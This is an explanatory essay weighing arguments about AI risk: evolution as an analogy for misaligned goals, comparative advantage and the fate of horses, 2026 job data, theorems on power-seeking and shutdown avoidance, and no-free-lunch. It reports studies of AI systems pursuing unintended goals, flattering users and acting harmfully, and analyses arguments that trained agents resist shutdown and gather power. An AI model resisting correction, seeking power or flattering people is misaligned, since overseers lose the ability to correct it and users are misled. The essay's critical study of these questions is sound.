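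Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, attributes the human leap in ability to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. When most other animals die, nearly everything their brains have learned is lost. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while evolution changes the genes once per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, Pope estimates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers do not run billions of steps of learning and then delete the result, so they cannot make a similar gain by starting to keep it.

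Pope makes a related argument about goals. Genes build a brain with a reward system, and each brain then learns from its own surroundings. A modern child, for example, learns to love ice cream by eating it. Evolution therefore did not train people in one environment and then release them into another. Modern people and their distant ancestors are the products of separate training runs, so a difference between them is weak evidence of how a single trained AI system will behave in a new setting. Pope compares relying on evolution as a guide to AI with studying car safety at a firm that fitted landmines as hubcaps.

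His account of the leap in abilities is persuasive, and he does not use it to rule out rapid progress by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research. His point about goals is less conclusive, because selection produced the human reward system, which rewards sweetness rather than the spreading of genes. Rewards that only roughly match the intended aim are a problem in AI training too, whether or not there is a second stage of learning.

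Another, more reassuring difference is that language models learn what people mean by honesty and harm from their training text, so developers can try to build goals around those concepts. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them want it. But a system can understand a goal without adopting it, just as people who have studied biology understand fitness without making it their aim.

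### Whether humans are a failure by evolution's measure

Some critics answer that humans have been successful at spreading their genes. There are more than eight billion people, and Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up over 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals. By this reasoning, a company should be largely satisfied if its AI met the company's goals as well as humans have spread their genes.

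Population is an imperfect measure, however, because selection changes how common a gene is compared with its alternatives, which can happen whether a species is growing or shrinking. The success may also be temporary, since birth rates have fallen in many countries as people have become richer. Replacing a population takes about 2.1 children per woman. At 1.5, each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the last, and after ten generations the population is about 3 per cent of its original size.

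That decline might not continue, because people who want large families leave more descendants, who may also want large families. Natural selection can correct the mismatch over many generations, but developers might not get a second chance with an AI system powerful enough to resist correction. The objection does show that a mind can want the wrong things and still produce the intended result for a very long time.

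### What one example can support

Defenders of the analogy reply that human evolution, whatever its peculiarities, is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence. That is a good reason to study it, but it does not make the case more representative.

One example is enough to refute a universal claim, so anyone who says that a system trained hard enough towards a goal must come to want that goal has to explain why humans did not. But one example is very little evidence of how often a mismatch occurs. Even if it happened in only 5 per cent of such processes, we would have a one in twenty chance of finding it in the single case we can observe.

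A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how far to go. For someone with no other information, after k occurrences in n trials, the probability of another occurrence in the next trial is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After one mismatch in one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a two-thirds chance of a mismatch in the next. The rule assumes that the next trial is of the same kind, which Pope disputes, and that all underlying rates were equally likely to begin with. Anyone who is nearly certain that AI will acquire the wrong goals therefore needs evidence besides human evolution.

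Reassuring comparisons have a similar weakness. People have often bred dogs for obedience and got it, but none of those dogs had general intelligence. A writer who cites only dogs or only humans has settled much of the question by the choice of example.

### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can now look for this mismatch directly in AI systems. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right end anyway. It had learned to pursue something that coincided with the reward during training, much as people evolved a taste for sweetness. Pope's objection about separate training runs does not apply here, because the same trained agent moved from one setting to the other.

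Language models provide further evidence. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure computer code and found that they then behaved badly in many unrelated situations. They also cite work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on how training for human approval can lead models to flatter people at the expense of accuracy. Batu El and James Zou found that models trained to compete with others for an audience's approval showed more harmful behaviour.

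Such results are not always evidence of a model's goals. Boudry argues that apparent deception by language models is largely role-play, since a model trained on human writing will continue a story about a rogue machine in the expected way. This could explain some dramatic cases in which researchers wrote the scenario, but not the behavior of the game-playing agent, which was not trained on stories.

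These experiments are better evidence than human evolution that training can produce unintended goals. Researchers can repeat them, count the failures and change the training to see what helps. When Langosco's team put the coin in random places in some training levels, the agent made the mistake less often. The analogy with evolution still matters to people who want to know what happens when a mind becomes far more capable than anything its training prepared it for. The experiments provide little evidence on that question so far, and the analogy offers one case, whose relevance is disputed.

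## Arguments from economics: comparative advantage and the fate of horses

The reassuring argument from trade theory depends on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817 when writing about trade between countries. Critics reply that engines replaced horses even though horses had a comparative advantage too.

### Reports and meals

Suppose that in an hour a person can write one report or cook four meals, while an hour of computing, with robots to handle the food, can produce 100 reports or 40 meals.

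| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Computing | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |

Computing is better at both jobs, but a person gives up only a quarter of a report to cook a meal, while computing gives up two and a half reports. This lost output is the opportunity cost, and the producer with the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage. Here the person has it in cooking and computing has it in reports.

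A hypothetical firm has an hour of computing and an hour of a person's work, and it needs four meals. If computing makes the meals, they take a tenth of an hour. Computing then writes 90 reports in the remaining time and the person writes one, for a total of 91. If the person cooks instead, computing can write 100 reports, so the firm gets nine more reports and the same number of meals.

The person and the owner of the computing can share this gain by trading. Both are better off if the owner gives the person between a quarter of a report and two and a half reports for each meal. At one report per meal, the person cooks for an hour and gets four reports instead of one. The owner gives up four reports for those meals instead of ten.

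This result from economics holds however large the machine's lead is, under two conditions. First, the opportunity costs must differ. If computing could make 400 meals an hour, each side would give up a quarter of a report per meal, and neither could gain from trade. Second, dealing with the person must take little time. An hour of the person's cooking saves six minutes of computing, so if giving the instructions and checking the food takes longer than that, the owner does better without the person.

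### How low the wage can go

The theorem shows that both sides can gain, but the person's wage may still be too low to live on. Computing needs only a tenth of an hour to match the four meals the person makes in an hour, so nobody with access to computing will pay more than the price of that tenth for an hour of the person's work. If computing costs $50 an hour, the person can earn at most $5 an hour. If it costs $1, the limit is 10 cents, even though the comparative advantage is the same.

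The fall in pay hurts workers less than it seems to, as long as competition also lowers the price of whatever computing can make. The table also includes a room at $30 a night, a price that assumes cheap computing does not make land cheaper.

| Price of an hour of computing | Highest hourly wage | Price of a meal | Meals that an hour's pay buys | Hours of work to pay for one night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
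| $50 | $5 | $1.25 | 4 | 6 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.025 | 4 | 300 |

The person can still buy as many meals as before but can no longer afford anywhere to live. So whether cheap computing makes workers poor depends largely on how much they need things that AI cannot make cheaper, such as land.

### Noah Smith's argument

In the widely discussed *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. He uses a textbook example in which a venture capitalist types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from more valuable deals.

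The venture capitalist needs help because his hours are limited. AI is similarly limited by computing power, which people do not need for their own work. In Smith's example, a unit of computing power could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could provide one worth only $200. If the same unit could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would lose $1,000, so the human doctor still sees the patient.

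That conclusion depends on the $2,000. Suppose companies build so much computing that the best remaining use for an extra unit is worth only $500, and its price falls to match. A patient could then buy the $1,000 appointment for $500 and come out $500 ahead. The human doctor could not match that even by working for free.

Smith answers that a richer society will find more to spend its money on, so the value of AI's best uses will keep rising however much computing there is. He may be right, but this is a forecast about demand that doesn't follow from trade theory. He also points out that the amount of computing at any moment is finite, which is true, but its price could still be very low.

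Ricardo's theory treats the number of workers on each side as fixed. That is reasonable for two countries over a few years, but an AI company can start another copy of a system in minutes if it has the chips, whereas raising and educating a person takes about twenty years. Companies have a reason to add computing as long as an extra unit earns more than it costs to build and run, and each addition pushes the price of computing down towards that cost.

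Smith's evidence that computing will stay scarce is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. But a more expensive factory can still produce cheaper computing if its chips are sufficiently better, as new factories have done for decades.

He acknowledges that people and AI both need energy, and that AI's owners could in principle bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford food. He thinks governments would prevent this. In the introduction to a 2026 repost of the essay, he stresses that he had only called plentiful jobs possible, and only if something limits AI without limiting people. He now presents the essay as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. This claim is much narrower than the headline's, and it depends partly on what governments do.

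### What happened to horses

The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, after tractors and cars had spread, about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms. The economist Brian Albrecht gives these figures in *You are not a horse* (2026), which disputes the comparison between horses and people.

Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something, since engines were not better at every task by exactly the same factor. That advantage did not save them, because a horse's work had to cover the cost of its keep. Smith explains that the land used for city stables and the time people spent looking after horses became more valuable in other uses. This one case refutes the claim that a comparative advantage always guarantees a living.

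The example of horses also weakens another common reassurance, that wages have risen through two centuries of mechanisation. The number of horses grew more than sixfold in the eighty years to 1920, while railways spread across the country, but this long growth alongside one kind of machine did not protect them from the next kind.

The comparison is much weaker as a forecast about people. The transfer claim is that human workers are to AI what horses were to engines. But horses' owners decided how many to breed and feed, whereas people own property and can vote for taxes and pensions. Many could therefore live on other income even if their labour became worthless, as retired people do now. A collapse in wages would still be a disaster for anyone without such income, but it would not by itself reduce the human population as engines reduced the number of horses.

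### Two replies to the comparison

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, meaning they were better by about the same factor at every job. AI, by contrast, might be a thousand times as productive as a human programmer but only twice as productive as an economist, so people could specialise where its advantage is smaller.

Tabarrok's account of horses is doubtful. Horses can find their own way home, feed themselves on grass and produce more horses, and early engines could do none of this. Uneven advantages don't keep wages up either. In the example of reports and meals, computing is 100 times better at one job and ten times better at the other, and the wage still falls as computing gets cheaper. Tabarrok concedes that people could produce more and earn less if the price of what they make falls far enough.

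He has a better point about tools. Farmers could drive tractors and horses could not, so farmers could still earn a good living as food became cheaper. But this benefit lasts only while tractors need drivers. He adds that people, unlike horses, own the machines and can spend the profits on one another's services.

Albrecht develops this last idea. When AI makes something cheaper, customers have money left over, and they spend it on something else. He defines a complete collapse in demand for human labour as a world where no purchase pays for any human work, whether in making the product, delivering it or cleaning the building. He thinks this very unlikely. Even if AI took over 85 per cent of the economy, and human labour made up only 30 per cent of the value of the rest, workers would still receive

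0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5 per cent of all spending. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is a bound only if his two assumed percentages are themselves minimums, and he offers them as an illustration.

The definition also makes his case too easy to prove. In 1960 there were three million working horses and mules, equal to 11 per cent of the number of horses in 1920, so by this standard not even horses suffered a complete collapse. But people who fear the fate of horses are worried about a fall on that scale.

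A small share of a large enough economy may still be a good income. If labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep total pay the same. That would take 88 years at 3 per cent annual growth, or 14 years at 20 per cent, a rate that Smith mentions as a possibility with advanced AI.

Albrecht offers history as evidence that spending will keep going to human workers. Americans spent most of their money on goods in 1929, but now spend about two thirds of it on services, which tend to use more labour. He cites research attributing over three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. But hardly any machines could teach a class or comfort a patient during that period. If AI learns to do these jobs, people could spend more on services without spending more on human labour.

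An experiment he cites is more directly relevant. When people learned that others could not buy an identical artwork, they valued it 44 per cent more if a person had made it but only 21 per cent more if AI had. This suggests that some buyers will pay extra for human work, but it does not show how much of an economy such purchases could support.

Albrecht takes the strongest opposing argument from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing new products that compete with human ones. Original Coke once had half of the American soda market, but its share fell below 20 per cent as companies introduced other drinks, even though many customers stayed loyal. Human services could lose market share in the same way. Albrecht replies that new products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. That would be necessary for wages to fall to zero, but they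 could fall a long way without it.

### What a full model adds

Each of these arguments covers one effect, but a full economic model has to determine prices, wages and the division of labour together. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, does this for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale University and has sat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

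His first premise is that a finite amount of computing will eventually be able to do any given kind of work, with robots where necessary. This includes therapy, where he assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. His second premise is that the total amount of computing grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and the owners of computing each receive the value of what they add.

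Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. His first result is that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

Restrepo notes that Ricardo's theory allows for this, although comparative advantage appears to call for people to specialise in one thing and AI in another. When one country is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets their relative price. Suppose, similarly, that people do all the cooking while computing grows a thousandfold. Reports multiply, but the number of meals stays the same. If meals are a bottleneck, they become so valuable that it is worth using computing for cooking as well.

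In the example, a meal then costs two and a half reports, the top of the range. The person gets the whole gain from trade, and the hourly wage equals the price of a tenth of an hour of computing. Restrepo's general formula is

W = A × C

where W is the wage, C is the computing needed to replace the worker at the worker's most computationally demanding task, and A is the output that one more unit of computing adds. People whose supplementary work nobody automates earn less than this, because at a higher wage automating their work would pay.

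The formula settles part of the disagreement between Smith and his critics. In the basic model, A approaches a positive constant as computing grows, so computing always has some valuable alternative use, as Smith said. But because A does not rise without limit, neither do wages. Restrepo also considers a version in which AI does scientific research. Better technology then makes both people and computing more productive, and the same reasoning implies that wages would keep rising.

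In both versions, labour's share of income approaches zero. Once AI can do all bottleneck work, the share in the basic model cannot exceed

H / (Q + H)

where Q is all the computing in the economy and H is the computing it would take to replace every worker. As a rough guide to H, Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. With the lower figure and ten billion people, H is 10²⁶.

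| Computing in the economy (operations per second) | Upper limit on labour's share |
|---|---|
| 10²¹, Restrepo's figure for the present | 99.999% |
| 10²⁶ | 50% |
| 10²⁸ | 1% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.01% |

By Restrepo's figures, computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and about a thousandfold again by 2025. If it kept growing at the 2007–2025 rate, it would reach 10²⁶ around thirty years after 2025. Faster construction would shorten that time, and so would AI that needs less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

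### Why total wages might still rise

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income vanishes, but he proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything as people did before, they would earn the old wages. In a competitive market, their work in the rest of the economy must be worth at least that much, because otherwise moving them would increase total output and they would already have moved.

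The proof requires that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, the people in the zone have to outbid AI companies for it, and their old way of life may cost more than they can produce. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that even if it did not, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that total can rise while wages fall, so a tenant who has only wages could still be worse off.

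The result also concerns workers as a group, and some could lose a great deal. If computing is scarce during the transition, automation is gradual and people have time to change jobs. If computing is plentiful and each task is automated as soon as someone works out how, wages can drop suddenly. People whose skills AI cannot yet replace may earn unusually high pay until AI can do all their tasks. Smith recommends another model, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages also drop sharply when machines take over the last task.

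Optimists cite Restrepo for the positive wages and the higher total, while pessimists cite him for the limit on wages and labour's vanishing share. If output grew a thousandfold while wages doubled, labour's share would fall from 60 per cent to 0.12 per cent, and almost all income would go to whoever owned the computing. Restrepo therefore discusses a universal income and public ownership of computing. His title refers to another loss, which is that hardly anyone would notice if half of all workers stopped work after AGI, whereas today the economy would collapse.

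None of this shows that AGI is coming or that markets will remain competitive if a few companies own most of the computing power. The model also leaves out politics and the possibility that AI systems could themselves control resources.

### American jobs in late 2026

The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent. Rainey (2026) collected economists' reactions in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Carl Weinberg found the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work have it. Heather Long called it "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring and hourly pay had risen 3 per cent in a year while prices rose 3.7 per cent.

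They could disagree because the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Unemployment can fall when people stop looking for work, and the economy then needs fewer new jobs to keep the rate steady. Economists cited in Lichtenberg's *'Welcome to the new zero'* (2026) say the number of new jobs needed may now be close to zero. An unemployment rate of 4 per cent rules out the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but it cannot show whether AI is discouraging companies from hiring.

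Office work gives more reason for concern. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers suspect AI, but they also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The size of the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

Several studies try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations or groups of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records up to September 2025. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo compared occupations by how much people use AI for their tasks. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examined new graduates by subject. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment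 among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Fairlie and Wu looked at unemployment in the summer of 2026.

| Study | Group | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI | 16% relative fall | Less affected than jobs |
| Edlich and Slok | Occupations with high AI use | No detectable effect | 6.7% decline in real wage growth |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates in the most exposed subjects | Employment down 5 percentage points | Down 13% |
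| Fairlie and Wu | All recent graduates aged 22–25 | No significant rise in unemployment | Not part of the comparison |

The last two results conflict less than they seem to. Harm to graduates in a few subjects could be too small to see in the average for all graduates. A programmer who takes a job in a shop also still counts as employed, and the Census Bureau paper attributes part of the loss in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. The first two results are harder to reconcile, since one shows the effect mainly in jobs and the other only in pay. They cover different age groups and measure exposure differently, so a reader who cites only one of them will reach a conclusion that depends on which one they chose.

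Such evidence can test claims about the present. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates might face their highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no such jump. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", which is hard to reconcile with the fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. The data may miss new kinds of work, though. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains that standard statistics are slow to capture jobs that new technologies create.

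The same figures are little help in judging whether AI will replace people as tractors replaced horses, or in judging Restrepo's long-run results, because both concern AI that can do nearly all work, which current systems cannot. A count of American horses in 1920 would not have shown that tractors were about to replace them. Predictions with dates are easier to check. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Employment figures for 2030 will show whether it has, but if it has not, someone could still argue that the prediction was not wrong because he said "could".

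## Theorems used to show that AI must be dangerous or cannot be

People on both sides of the AI dispute cite mathematical theorems. Some have used a theorem about power to argue that advanced AI will resist its makers, and others have used a theorem about guessing to argue that AI can never far surpass people. Most of the theorems cited are correct, unlike the meaningless equation that impressed Eriksson's participants, so the weak point is usually the transfer claim.

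### Three end states

The usual argument about loss of control relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to express part of this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). A revised version appeared at a leading AI conference in 2021.

A simple case shows how the argument works. Suppose an AI system must end up permanently in room A, in room B, or shut down. Each of these three states has a random reward between 0 and 1, independent of the others, and the system picks the state with the highest reward. All three are equally likely to have it, so the system avoids shutdown two times in three. With 999 rooms, it would avoid shutdown 999 times in 1,000. The system has no fear of shutdown and avoids it only because the highest reward is more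 likely to be in one of the rooms.

The theorem applies to any set of rewards, random or not, and covers every way of arranging them among the states. With rewards of 9, 5 and 2, there are six arrangements. Shutdown gets the 9 in two of them, and a room gets it in the other four. The general result is only that ending up somewhere else is best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown is, which is a weaker claim than "two in three".

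Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best result an agent can still achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is shut down gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can still choose between two outcomes gets the higher of two such numbers, which averages 2/3, so it has more power. Power in this sense need not involve control over anyone else.

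Even in the model, the move that leads to more power is not always the better choice. In one example from the paper, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The second move is optimal twice as often, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. According to a footnote in the paper, some may be more likely than others, and the discussion section notes that designers usually try to specify a good reward. This matters because if developers tried to make systems accept shutdown and succeeded nine times in ten, nine in ten of those systems would accept it, however many other arrangements were possible.

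The theorem also requires that the environment have a finite number of states and that the agent always know which state it is in. The outcomes available after one choice must include a matching copy of those available after the other. Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, where running into a ghost ends the game at once and staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. But if a ghost moved at random, a player could not be certain of reaching any particular final screen, and the two sets of outcomes might not match in the way the theorem requires.

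Finally, the agent must be optimal, meaning it follows the best possible plan for getting reward. The shutdown result also requires that the agent care only about its average reward over an unlimited future. Trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings. They may not even be trying to get reward, as the game-playing agent that ignored the coin showed.

A trained system that fails these conditions could still resist shutdown, but the theorem would not be the reason to expect it.

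### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Turner and colleagues warned that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". But they wrote that the kind of agents they studied "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

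Alexander Turner, the lead author, went further in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he said that if an AI chose outcomes by maximising an objective, only "a very small set of objective functions" would avoid catastrophe. In his doctoral thesis (Turner 2022), he also suggests that because most agents' goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". This adds the premise that most goals conflict with ours. It also treats the share of possible goals that conflict with ours as the chance that a real system will have such a goal.

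The most detailed case against this use of the theorems is *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024). He points out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it at any cost. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and the theorems do not show how strongly they would want it.

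Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown matters mainly at a later stage of the argument, when a system already has catastrophic aims and people are trying to stop it. This understates the problem a little, because a system that resisted shutdown for any reason would prevent its developers from correcting ordinary mistakes, even if it did not aim to rule anyone.

### Dreamland

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) returns to the theorem with an example in which it supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep.

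If Dreamland has 98 states and the rooms are still A and B, then with independent random rewards the best state is in Dreamland 98% of the time. By the same counting used to predict that the system would avoid shutdown, it will now almost always go to Dreamland and stay there. If this prediction is sound, developers can easily make AI safe by adding a Dreamland with enough states.

A defender of the theorem would probably say that a clever system would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but accepting it means giving up the original argument. If a system can treat 98 states as one, the number of states does not determine what it will do. That depends on how it values them, which the theorem does not specify.

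Thorstad's other main objection is that the share of rearranged rewards that favor an action doesn't show how likely an agent is to take it. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange the four numbers, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share, but it would not make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and moral understanding and were not assigned at random.

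This is a good objection to the counting argument but a weaker reason for reassurance. Thorstad thinks that even an imperfect superintelligence with imperfect training would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that current systems understand morality, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do, and a system can understand morality without being motivated by it. Thorstad's stated conclusion is only that the leading arguments have not established the claim they depend on.

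### What the follow-up repaired

Critics of the 2021 paper often objected that real systems are not optimal. Turner and Tadepalli largely answered this objection in 2022 in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that similar results hold for many decision-making procedures, as long as they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing a procedure's goal or some other setting can redirect it from one outcome to another.

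The three end states show why optimality matters so little. Suppose a clumsy agent picks the best state only 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent of the time. Its chance of ending in shutdown is

(1/3 × 0.6) + (2/3 × 0.2) = 1/3

which is the same as for the perfect agent. The clumsy agent makes many mistakes, but none of them favours shutdown in particular. By contrast, a machine that shuts down at a set time whatever its goal is not retargetable in this respect, and the result does not apply to it.

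The follow-up also drops the requirement that the agent can see the whole state of its world. But it still counts possible settings, and companies do not choose settings by rearranging them at random, so Thorstad's objection about rearranged values applies to the newer theorem too.

Turner has since joined the critics of how people use his work. He still likes the mathematics, but he thinks the first paper strongly encouraged the mistaken idea that a trained system's aim is to get reward. He considers the focus on optimal agents misleading for anyone trying to make AI safe. He hesitated to publicise the follow-up, fearing it would reinforce misguided worries about machines that maximise a single quantity.

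Turner has also argued against the claim that danger lies in the space of possible plans, whatever the AI is like. Suppose the plan most likely to succeed at some task is dangerous, and a safe plan is slightly less likely to work. A system that selects plans only by their chance of success will choose the dangerous one, while a system that rules out dangerous plans will choose the safe one. So predicting which plan an AI will pick requires an assumption about how it chooses. He does not conclude from this that advanced AI is safe.

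### No free lunch

The reassuring case concerns the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could design better AI, which would design still better AI and soon leave people far behind. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against it in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. One of his arguments was that general intelligence does not exist, because every mind is specialised for certain problems. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert and others proved in several versions in the 1990s. Put simply, no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

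To see why, suppose someone must guess the answers to two yes-or-no questions without having seen either answer, and the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely.

| True answers | Score for guessing "yes, yes" | Score for guessing "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| No, yes | 1 | 0 |
| No, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two guesses also average one right answer out of two. If every combination of answers is equally likely, studying earlier examples does not help, because they provide no information about later questions.

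The standard reply, which Eliezer Yudkowsky made to Chollet in 2017, is that the real world is not an average over all possible worlds. Suppose someone looks out of the window to see whether it is raining, predicts the same for five minutes later, and is right nine times in ten. Averaged over all possible worlds, as in the theorem, the same method would be right half the time. Most of those worlds have no pattern to learn. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible sets of answers, and nearly all of them look like a series of coin tosses.

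If the theorem ruled out a machine that is better than people at most things, it would also rule out people being better than chimpanzees at most things. Even if human intelligence is specialised for the problems of being human, as Chollet could reply, those problems turned out to include designing computers and flying to the Moon. An AI system with an equally broad specialism, and more skill within it, could do everything that worries people who expect an intelligence explosion without doing well on patternless problems.

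The abilities of general-purpose models by late 2026 also count against the idea that AI must stay narrow. Chollet's examples of AI in 2017 were systems that played Go or sorted images into categories. OpenAI (2026), in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reported that its general models could design new proteins, usually a job for specialised biology models, although specialised models helped to choose the candidates. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could succeed half the time on some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

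These results do not show that an intelligence explosion will happen. Chollet also argued that a mind needs a suitable environment to develop in, and that science advances at a steady pace even as the resources devoted to it grow. Those arguments do not depend on the theorem and need separate answers. The theorem still implies that any learner has to make assumptions about its world, and will do badly if they are wrong.

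### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could finish. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and needs only a program that matches it somewhat better than chance. They argue that a fast method for finding such a program would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. It treats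 human behaviour as if it could follow almost any pattern, but human behaviour follows particular patterns, which a particular learning system may be well suited to find. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for what real learning systems can easily learn. This objection is strong, because a problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases that matter. For example, finding the shortest route through many towns is intractable in general, yet delivery firms plan good routes every day. Even a repaired proof would offer limited reassurance, since an AI system could be dangerous without being human-like.

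### Questions about a proof's assumptions

A reader who cannot follow a proof can often find out which cases it counts. When a writer says that a theorem covers "most" goals or "all" problems, the reader can ask why the cases should be treated as equally likely, or why all of them matter. Turner and colleagues counted rearranged rewards, and Wolpert averaged over every possible set of answers. Real developers and real weather produce only some of those cases, and produce some more often than others.

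Non-specialists can also ask whether the same reasoning would prove something plainly false. Anyone can see without mathematics that doctors diagnose illnesses better than a coin toss does, so a theorem that seems to rule out successful learning must be about some other situation. Dreamland is a test of the same kind, but devising it took someone who understood the model.

Readers can also look for where the proof stops. Mathematicians usually mark that point with words such as "conjecture", "suggest" or "extrapolating", and anyone can read the discussion at the end of a paper. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, for example, warns there that it does not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

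Readers can also ask whether the conclusion changes without the assumption a critic attacks. Real systems are not optimal, but that criticism alone does little to weaken the argument, because Turner and Tadepalli showed that a similar result holds without optimality. Nobody has shown that the result survives if developers can make some goals much more likely than others. Whether they can do so reliably for very capable systems depends on how training works, and no theorem in this dispute has settled it.

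## Choosing between experts without knowing their subject

Asking about a proof's assumptions will not settle every dispute about AI. When it doesn't, a non-specialist has to decide which expert to believe. This is the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) describes the novice as someone who either has no opinions on the subject or does not trust their own opinions enough to use them to judge the experts.

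Goldman compares the novice with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. For experts, Goldman suggests five sources of evidence: how they argue, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their expertise, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

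### How experts argue

A novice who cannot check an expert's premises can still compare how two experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other leaves those rebuttals unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first expert knows more.

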